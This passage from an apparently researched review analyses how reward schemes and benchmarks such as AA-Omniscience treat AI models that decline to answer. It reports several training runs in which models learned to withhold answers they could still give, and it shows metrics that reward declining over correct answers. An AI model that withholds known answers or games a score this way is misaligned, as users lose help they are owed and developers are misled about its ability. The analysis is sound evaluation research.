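| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| Ternary reward, deflection earns 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
| Ternary reward, deflection earns −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
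| Ternary reward, deflection earns 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 |

Training with the standard ternary reward more than halved the wrong answers and still raised accuracy above the prompted model's. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained this way declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong. The models trained with a binary reward or on reference answers got nearly all of these questions wrong.

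Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude from the last three rows that a reward of 0 for deflecting gives the best balance. But they judge the models by a score that also gives deflections 0, so the result is close to circular. If each deflection were worth half a point in the final score, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for deflecting would lead by 51.6 to 49.2.

### Does training for deflection lower accuracy?

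It usually does, and the size of the loss depends on the comparison. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran the ternary reward as a baseline for their own method, training and testing on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The table combines their results with the averages that Wei, Yang and colleagues report for four benchmarks. Each cell gives the percentage right, then the percentage wrong.

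| Study and model | Prompting only | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Yang and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Wei, Yang and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B, without documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Wei, Yang and colleagues: Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Wei, Yang and colleagues: Qwen2.5 7B, without documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
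| Gao and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 |
| Gao and colleagues: Qwen2.5 7B | 23.0 / 44.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 |

Ternary training lowered accuracy in five of the six rows compared with prompting, by 1 to 11 points, and in all six compared with the binary reward, by 6 to 25 points. The binary reward is the fairer comparison, since both models had further training and differ only in how the reward treats deflections. The share of wrong answers fell much further, by at least 28 points in every row. Larger models may lose less accuracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, the averages that Wei, Yang and colleagues report imply 50.7% accuracy with prompting and 50.9% after ternary training, while wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%.

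Accuracy can be lower because a model has lost knowledge, withholds answers it could still give, or missed gains that other training would have brought. The deflection rate helps distinguish these causes. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 83.0% right with prompting but only 16.3% after fine-tuning on reference answers. The fine-tuned model never deflected, so it had lost the ability to solve most of the problems, at least in the way it now answered. After ternary training, it got 84.6% right and deflected on 2.7%. This is only one test outside the training material, but it gives no sign that the ternary reward damages a model's general ability.

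The evidence for withholding is better. Che and colleagues trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) under a penalty for wrong answers. Within ten training steps, it was declining questions it could still solve.

Part of the gap probably also comes from accuracy gains that the model trained with the ternary reward never made. In the rerun by Gao and colleagues, the binary reward raised Llama's accuracy from 38.7% to 56.3%. A model that starts declining early gives fewer right answers, so training has fewer to reinforce. The Llama model with the ternary reward declined 53.6% of the questions, and about 40% of the withheld answers would have to be right to close the gap with the binary model. Researchers can't confirm or rule this out from the published counts. They would have to ask for the withheld answers or compare the models at equal coverage.

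### Collapse into constant deflection

Models trained with some rewards and graders stop answering almost entirely. Wei, Yang and colleagues saw this when they replaced the language model that graded responses with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model got 3.6% of the questions wrong and, judging by its net score of −3.6, almost none right. The checker probably rejected many right answers because of their wording, so answering earned less reward on average than declining.

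Gao and colleagues trace the problem to early training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and deflections. In such a group, any reward that ranks deflection above error pushes the model towards declining. Once every response in a group is a deflection, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. They therefore reward deflection only if no response in the group is right, and penalize it otherwise. They also train partly with a binary reward at first, so that the model learns to answer before learning to decline. With these changes, Llama answered 42.7% of the questions in Natural Questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly. Its net score of 26.0 was modestly higher than the 23.4 achieved with the plain ternary reward, but its accuracy was still well below the binary model's 56.3%.

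Che and colleagues explain mathematically why a model may not recover after it stops answering. A model that seldom answers gets little feedback about answering, so the push back towards answering weakens as it answers less. Training usually includes a second force that pulls the model towards its original behaviour, but they prove that in their setting this pull weakens by the same factor. Besides the option to deflect, the result requires that answering everything loses points on average and that the model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so that hard questions make it decline easy ones too. As the model answers less, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. The proof covers simplified models rather than ordinary language models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did collapse as predicted, while a 7-billion-parameter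 model eventually started answering again, though in only one run.

The deflection reward is also a poor control for how cautious a model becomes. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, a deflection reward of r sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied r in separate training runs. At −1, where a deflection scores the same as an error, the models answered nearly everything. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little from there to 0, although the threshold rises from 5% to 50% over that range. The Llama model in the earlier table responded more gradually, deflecting on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.5.

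Other models are even more sensitive. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents, which look up information before answering. When training started from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led them to refuse 99.9% of questions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model almost never declined multiple-choice medical questions when the reward for declining was −0.5, but always declined when it was 0.3. A 4-billion-parameter model from another family declined 41.0% of them at 0.3. The same method failed on open-ended questions because the models said "I don't know" too rarely at the start for the reward to reinforce it.

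### Rewarding confidence instead

A model can avoid this trap if it always answers during training and also states how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces one version of this method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. If the model states a confidence s between 0 and 1, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − s)² and a wrong one earns −s². The squared terms are the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error.

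For an answer with probability q of being right, the expected reward is highest, at q², when the stated confidence s equals q. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. The reward needs both parts because a model scored only on its confidence could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

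Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with a reward for right answers alone, but RLCR reduced the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers from 0.37 to 0.03. A developer can then decide after training when the system should deflect, by withholding answers whose stated confidence is below p/(1 + p). If the penalty p changes, the developer can adjust the cut-off without retraining the model. Che and colleagues recommend the same approach, which gave higher coverage and accuracy in their experiments than training on the penalty directly.

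The cut-off is only as reliable as the model's stated confidence. On six datasets outside the training material, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was still 0.21 with RLCR, compared with 0.46 when training rewarded only right answers. With errors that large, a system that withholds every answer below 50% confidence could still give many answers that are more likely wrong than right.

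## AA-Omniscience: a net score and a hallucination rate

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently of their developers, published AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall. Its main score is the net score that CRAG also uses, so a model raises its expected score by answering when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which rises when a model correctly answers a question that it used to decline. Artificial Analysis now counts this rate towards its overall ranking of models, so a very accurate model can lose points there by getting more questions right.

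### Questions, prompt and labels

The original benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people increasingly use language models and where precise facts matter. Together these fields account for 44% of US wages.

A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the poor ones. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, so that only one answer fits. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because that tests familiarity with the source rather than Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several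 companies to make sure the set was hard. They concede that GPT-5's wording might favour other models in the GPT-5 family.

Models answer without documents or tools. The prompt instructs the model to give only the answer, and to be clear if it doesn't know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer. The prompt doesn't specify how much better. A second model, at launch Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labels each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Each model answers the questions once. When the researchers ran a sample of models ten times, the scores barely changed.

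Artificial Analysis originally called the main score the Omniscience Index and now calls it the Net Score. It is 100(c − i)/n, so it ranges from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate, H, is i/(p + i + a), where p is the number of partly correct answers, not a penalty.

A partly correct answer earns nothing, like a deflection. Answering therefore raises the expected net score whenever a fully right answer is more likely than a wrong one, even if both chances are below 50%. For example, a model with a 40% chance of being right, a 30% chance of being partly right and a 30% chance of being wrong should answer. A model that can give only the rough size of a number also risks little by giving a rounded figure. Other kinds of imprecision do lose points. For example, "1.5" counts as incorrect when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library.

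### How the net score reordered the launch results

These results are now out of date, but they show how much a ranking by net score can differ from a ranking by accuracy. The first two columns and the net score of Claude 4.1 Opus come from Jackson and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from those. GPT-5 (high) is GPT-5 set to reason at length before it answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Attempted accuracy | Net score |
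|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 54% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% | −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high) had the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave many more wrong answers, so its net score was about 10 points lower than Grok 4's. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate than either but had the highest net score of the 36 models. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, got fewer than half as many questions right as GPT-5 (high), yet its net score was higher.

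Jackson and colleagues place Haiku among models with "lower knowledge and higher reliability". The label is a little misleading, because when Haiku did answer, it was right about 42% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5. It came out ahead because it answered far fewer questions. One model attempted only 42% of the questions, and the next lowest share was 65%. That model is almost certainly Haiku, since Haiku's right and wrong answers together cover only 38% of the questions.

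Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models like Haiku may suit systems with search tools, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. This is plausible, but the benchmark can't test it because the models are given no tools. A model that declines a question on the benchmark might still fail to search when it needs to in a system with tools.

General ability was a poor guide to the net score. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's broader tests but badly on this one because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, outscored the much newer Kimi K2 Thinking. Among models with published weights, larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The leader also changed with the subject, so the overall rank is a weak basis for choosing a model for one field. Claude 4.1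 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### A refusal to answer would have come fourth

Only three models scored above zero at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a system declining all 6,000 questions would therefore have ranked 4th of 36. They add that no model did this.

The result depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on the formula. On an easier set, most models would give more right answers than wrong ones, and a system that always deflects would rank near the bottom. Such a system also falls in the ranking as models improve. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* counted four positive scores among 40 models at that point. The lead came mainly from Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which was 14 points higher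 than Grok 4's.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. Constant deflection would still score 0, but the four models in the table would all score above it:

| Model | Net score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | just above 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5 (high) | −10 | 14 |
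| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −6 | 5 |

GPT-5 would also overtake Haiku. But the smaller penalty would lower the implied threshold for answering from one half to one third, so models could gain by giving answers that are wrong almost two times in three. That seems a large drawback for a change that fixes a problem no tested model had caused, and Artificial Analysis has kept the full penalty.

### What the hallucination rate measures

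The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. When a figure of 91% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash spread online, VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* had to explain that it was not the share of the model's answers that were wrong. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the remaining 6% or so.

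The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It leaves out lucky guesses and includes questions that the model declined despite knowing the answer. The rate is therefore an imperfect measure of how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know the right one, although VICE describes it that way and Jackson and colleagues describe it similarly.

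Over-deflection therefore makes the rate look better. In setting C of the worked example, the model gives 5 wrong answers and declines 65 questions, 20 of which it would have got right. Its hallucination rate is 5/70, or 7%. If it answered those 20 correctly instead of declining, the rate would rise to 5/50, or 10%, even though it made no new errors.

The rate goes up in the same way whenever a right answer replaces a deflection, because the number of wrong answers stays the same while the denominator shrinks. The table below shows the effect of changing one response for a model with some wrong answers and some deflections.

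| Change to one response | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection becomes right | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Deflection becomes wrong | Unchanged | Falls | Rises |
| Wrong answer becomes right | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Deflection becomes partly correct | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Wrong answer becomes partly correct | Unchanged | Rises | Falls |

The first two rows both raise the rate. If the hallucination rate were the only score, no level of confidence would make answering worthwhile. The same is true of the rate in *MedMemoryBench*.

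A model with modest knowledge can thus have a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers the updated question set, reports the lowest rate, 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. That model is not among the top three by net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The hallucination rate is still worth reporting because it can describe how a model handles questions it can't answer, regardless of how many it can. Consider a hypothetical model that answers every question it knows. When it doesn't know the answer, it makes one up 40% of the time, never guessing right by luck, and declines otherwise. Its hallucination rate is 40% whether it knows a tenth of the answers or nine tenths, while its accuracy and share of wrong answers change with the difficulty of the questions.

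When such a model learns new facts, its wrong answers and deflections fall in proportion, so the rate stays the same. The rate rises only when the new right answers come disproportionately from questions that the model used to decline. The higher rate then accurately describes the model's remaining failures, more of which are wrong answers, but it is a bad reason to take points away from a model that has improved.

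### Accuracy and caution as separate parts of a ranking

Artificial Analysis does take points away in this situation, because the hallucination rate counts toward its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. When AA-Omniscience joined the index in January 2026, accuracy and one minus the hallucination rate were counted separately, at 6.25% each, rather than combined in a net score. Their weights became 8% and 4%, respectively, in June, then 10% and 5% in September. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the same weights for the version 5.0 series, which began in October.

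In its announcement of the June version, Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the new weights as part of a shift towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. It does not explain there why it scores accuracy and caution separately, or why it gives accuracy twice the weight. One likely motive is convenience, since the net score can be negative, as it was for most models at launch, whereas the two parts both run from 0 to 100%.

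Artificial Analysis publishes the weights, and the rest of the analysis is arithmetic from them. Out of 15 points, a model earns

S = 10 × c/n + 5 × (1 − H).

The table applies this formula to the worked example and to models tested on the original 6,000 questions. Those models' original totals differ from the ones in the table because the weights were different at the time.

| System | Accuracy part (of 10) | Non-hallucination part (of 5) | Total (of 15) | Implied threshold |
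|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Setting B | 4.5 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 58% |
| Setting C | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 43% |
| Always deflects | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 3.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 71% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 41% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.6 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 64% |

B and C score almost the same, as they do on the net score. A model that answers everything and gets half of it right scores no higher than a system that never answers, and GPT-5 (high) scores slightly lower. The formula can also reverse a ranking by net score. VentureBeat reports net scores of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro and 10 for Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus has the higher two-part total because it guessed less.

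To find the implied threshold, let w be one minus accuracy, so that n − c = wn, and consider one question that the model is about to decline. If it answers correctly, the accuracy part rises by 10/n. The hallucination rate also rises, by about H/(wn) on a large question set, which costs 5H/(wn). If it answers wrongly, the rate rises by 1/(wn), which costs 5/(wn). With a probability q of being right, answering raises the expected total when

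q × (10 − 5H/w) > (1 − q) × 5/w.

Multiplying both sides by w/5 gives q(2w − H) > 1 − q, and so

q > 1/(1 + 2w − H).

The threshold starts at one third for a system that has answered nothing, and it rises with accuracy and with the hallucination rate. More accurate models must therefore be more confident before answering is worthwhile. One possible defence is that people are less likely to check the answers of a model that is usually right. But the threshold also depends on how hard the other questions are, as it does with the F-score. For Gemini 3 Pro it is 96%, far above the net score's threshold of one half.

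When H exceeds 2w, the threshold passes 100%, and the model loses points by answering instead of declining, even if its answer is correct. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and 50 wrong, and declines the other 50. Its accuracy is 90% and its hallucination rate is 50%, for a total of 9 + 2.5 = 11.50. If it correctly answers one of the questions it declined, the accuracy part rises to 9.01. But the hallucination rate rises to 50/99, or 50.5%, so the hallucination part falls to 2.47 and the total falls to 11.48.

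The loss from one question is small, but the losses add up. If the model learned the answers to all 50 questions that it used to decline, it would have 950 right and 50 wrong, and its net score would rise from 85 to 90. But every remaining failure would be a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate would be 100% and its total would drop to 9.5. Two points on the Intelligence Index matter because in June 2026, Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 one point apart.

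Only a model with more than 50% accuracy can lose points in this way, because H can't exceed 1. None of the four launch models in the first table was that accurate, and Gemini 3 Pro fell just short of the point where this happens, with H at 88% and 2w at 92%. Newer models have reached it. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 on the updated questions. These figures imply that it got about 22% wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 69%, which is above its 2w of 64%. It earns about 8.4 of the 15 points, but would earn only 7.8 if it turned every deflection and partly correct answer into a right answer.

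The equal weights used from January to June 2026 were worse. A system that always deflected would have earned 6.25 of the 12.5 points available, and a model could beat it only if its accuracy was higher than its hallucination rate. None of the models in the table did. Gemini 3 Pro would have earned 4.1 points and Claude Opus 4.5 5.3. Accuracy now counts twice as much, so a model's accuracy only has to exceed half its hallucination rate for it to outscore a system that always deflects. Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether this was the purpose of the change.

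A system that never answered anything would still rank last on the Intelligence Index, since it would score zero on the other benchmarks. The points it gets for declining are easier to see within one category. Raschka, who lists the index alongside descriptions of model designs, also calculates a score for each of the index's four categories. The General category contains AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult exam questions. A system that declined every question in both would score 20 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for Mistral Large 4.

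If the second part of the formula used the share of wrong answers, i/n, instead of the hallucination rate, a right answer would always add points, and the implied threshold would be one third for every model. Also giving the two parts equal weights of 7.5 would raise the threshold to one half. The total would then be 7.5 × (1 + (c − i)/n), which is the net score rescaled to run from 0 to 15.

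## Explicit confidence targets: telling the model the penalty

Artificial Analysis tells models that a wrong answer is worse than an admission of ignorance, but not how much worse, so a model can't calculate how confident it should be before answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the penalty in the instructions. The same model could then answer more or less cautiously depending on each test's penalty. In experiments so far, most models have adapted much less than the stated penalty requires, and small changes in wording have often affected them more than the penalty did.

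### Why right-or-wrong grading never favours deflection

Adam Kalai and his colleagues trace hallucinations to two causes. One is the first stage of training, when a model learns the statistics of a large body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The other is the way models are evaluated. Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, but developers want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give no credit for declining. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

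The claim about benchmarks rests on a short proof. It assumes that a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including declining to answer. It also assumes that there are finitely many possible responses and at least one is right, though the model may not know which.

1. A deflection earns 0 for certain.
2. Because at least one response is right, the probabilities that the model assigns to each response being right add up to at least 1.
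3. At least one response must therefore have a probability q greater than 0, and it can't be a deflection.
4. Giving that response earns q points on average, which is more than 0.

Even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The same is true for a model with a search tool, since the proof doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from. The proof does assume that declining never counts as the right answer. BBQ, a test of social bias, is designed to break this assumption. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

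Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. They took the benchmarks featured on two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Nine of the ten gave no credit for declining to answer.

| What earns points | Benchmarks | Credit for deflecting |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right option | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
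| Choosing the right option or matching the reference answer exactly | BBH | None |
| Giving an answer equivalent to the reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Either of these, depending on the question | HLE | None |
| Following instructions that a program can check | IFEval | None |
| Writing a software fix that passes tests | SWE-bench | None |
| A rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

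Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with flaws such as hallucinations. A grader could therefore rate an invented answer above an honest "I don't know". Language model graders make this worse when they accept long but incorrect answers.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". But developers compete mainly on the few that leaderboards feature. A model that did well on a new hallucination test by declining to answer would still lose points on those, so Kalai and colleagues doubt that another specialised test would help much. They want the existing benchmarks to change their scoring.

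### The stated threshold

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This formula is the inverse of the one for CRAG's fixed penalty, where a penalty of p implies a threshold of p/(1 + p).

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for t = 0.75, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. At t = 0 the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading, and the instruction can ask for a best guess. Epoch AI in effect uses this version for SimpleQA Verified when it tells models that they are playing a guessing game.

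Some exams for people have used the same idea. India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted points for wrong answers and explained this in the instructions, so candidates could work out when a guess was worthwhile.

Kalai and colleagues want models to show behavioural calibration, which means answering when the chance of being right is above t and declining when it is below t, whatever value of t the instructions give. (The paper's definition reverses the inequality, so that the model would say "I don't know" when its chance is above t.) The model's decisions have to change correctly with t, but it doesn't have to state its confidence as a number.

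Researchers can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds. As t rises, the model should never answer a question it declined at a lower threshold, and at least a share t of its answers should be right. The second condition is too weak on its own. In setting B of the worked example, 69% of the answers are right, so the model meets a target of 60%. But its 65 answers include a group of 30 in which only half are right. At t = 0.6 the penalty is 1.5, so B scores 15 points, while C, which withholds those 30 answers, scores 22.5.

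### One model under several penalties

The table shows how many points each setting earns on the 100 questions as the threshold rises.

| Threshold t | Penalty | A | B | C | Always deflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 28.6 | 36.4 | 27.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −100 | −15 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −400 | −135 | −15 | 0 |

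The lead changes at penalties of 1/6, 1 and 6, as before, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 14%, 50% and 86%. Of the answers withheld at each successive step towards more caution, the same percentages are right: 14%, 50% and 86%. A step therefore raises the score once the threshold is above the share of right answers among those it withholds.

If the instructions don't state the penalty, the developer has to choose one level of caution in advance. A, B and C are each the best choice for some penalty, so a ranking of differently tuned models partly reflects which developer guessed the scorer's penalty. If the instructions do state it, the same model can behave like A at t = 0.1, like B at t = 0.3 and like C at t = 0.75, and earn the highest score in each row.

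Researchers write the rule on different scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every score by 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a 2026 version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, t points for a deflection and 0 for a wrong answer. These two scales and the original have the same threshold, but they give different results when scores are averaged over several thresholds. On the original scale, A's −400 at t = 0.9 would outweigh everything else in the average, whereas multiplying by 1 − t reduces it to −40.

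### Whether models follow the stated penalty

The proposal seems to have caught on mainly in research experiments. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied up to 100 points. They used two sets of very hard questions, HLE and GPQA Diamond, and the school maths problems of GSM8K. The models had to either answer and state their confidence or reply "ABSTAIN", and had to work out for themselves how confident they should be before answering.

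The models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty was severe. Instructing them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made hardly any difference. The table gives HLE results for five of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, for which the confidence threshold is at least 91%. "Consistent decisions" are those that match the best choice given the model's stated confidence. Scores are points per question divided by one plus the penalty.

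| Model | Average stated confidence | Consistent decisions | Score | Score if a program applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5 nano's average stated confidence was 51%, far below what the penalties required, but it usually answered anyway. For the last column, Wang and colleagues kept an answer only if its stated confidence reached the threshold. This raised all ten models' scores, so they could have scored better by acting on the confidence they stated. But none got above 0, the score for declining everything. Their stated confidence was too high, and many wrong answers passed the threshold.

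Stating the threshold t may work better than leaving the model to derive it from the penalty. The 2026 version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues tests four frontier models this way. According to Moon, all four declined to answer more often as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 they still scored lower than a system that always declines.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used 1,000 questions with four options each and confidence thresholds from 0 to 100%. Moon reports that large models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but that GPT-4o already declined 47% at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so the model should have answered every question. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, declined too rarely. With the wording used for the other models, it declined fewer than 5% of the questions until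 the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. Because they chose the paraphrase that made Gemma decline most often, the result is weaker evidence that Gemma follows thresholds in general.

Moon separated the effect of the wording from that of the threshold. He gave the same 500 short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at three stages of training, and to some larger models. One prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule. Another added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." A model that follows the rule should decline more questions as t rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The table shows the percentage of questions that the models declined.

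| Model | Rule only: t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With the extra line: t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

The extra line raised the average deflection rate by 71 points at t = 0.75, while raising the threshold made almost no difference or slightly lowered the rate. At 93%, the average could not rise much further, but Phi-4's rate could have risen much more and rose by only about 3 points. With the rule only, the 12 versions made inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of the questions, for example declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one.

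Other wording changes also affected deflection rates. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that permitted deflection without mentioning a threshold produced 55%. Prompts that state payoffs often include other guidance too, as in *I-CALM* (2026), so a rise in deflections doesn't show that the model responded to the payoffs. To show that, researchers have to change only the number in the prompt.

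A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. Moon tested this by showing each model one of its own answers, stating the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means the threshold had no effect and 1 means perfect rule-following, the 12 versions averaged 0.04, so they barely used the threshold even when told the probability. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but as the table shows, this didn't carry over to their decisions about ordinary questions. These are small open models, and the four frontier models in the 2026 paper did respond to the threshold, so size or training may matter.

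### Training a model to follow the threshold

An early attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the reward to match. The trained model made about the same number of errors at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a routine step in the training algorithm was removing most of the information about the penalty.

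As in the ternary-reward training on CRAG, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. In a group with three wrong answers and one deflection, a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) gives rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the deflection gets a value of +1.73. With a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9), the gaps between the rewards and the standard deviation are both nine times as large, so the deflection again gets +1.73 and the model receives the same feedback. The size of the penalty affects the feedback only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and a deflection, and such groups were rare.

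He and colleagues left out the division. The penalty then affected training, but it also grew without limit as t approached 1, so questions with high thresholds could dominate. To prevent this, they gradually shrank the rewards for those questions during training, keeping the ratio of reward to penalty fixed so that the threshold stayed the same.

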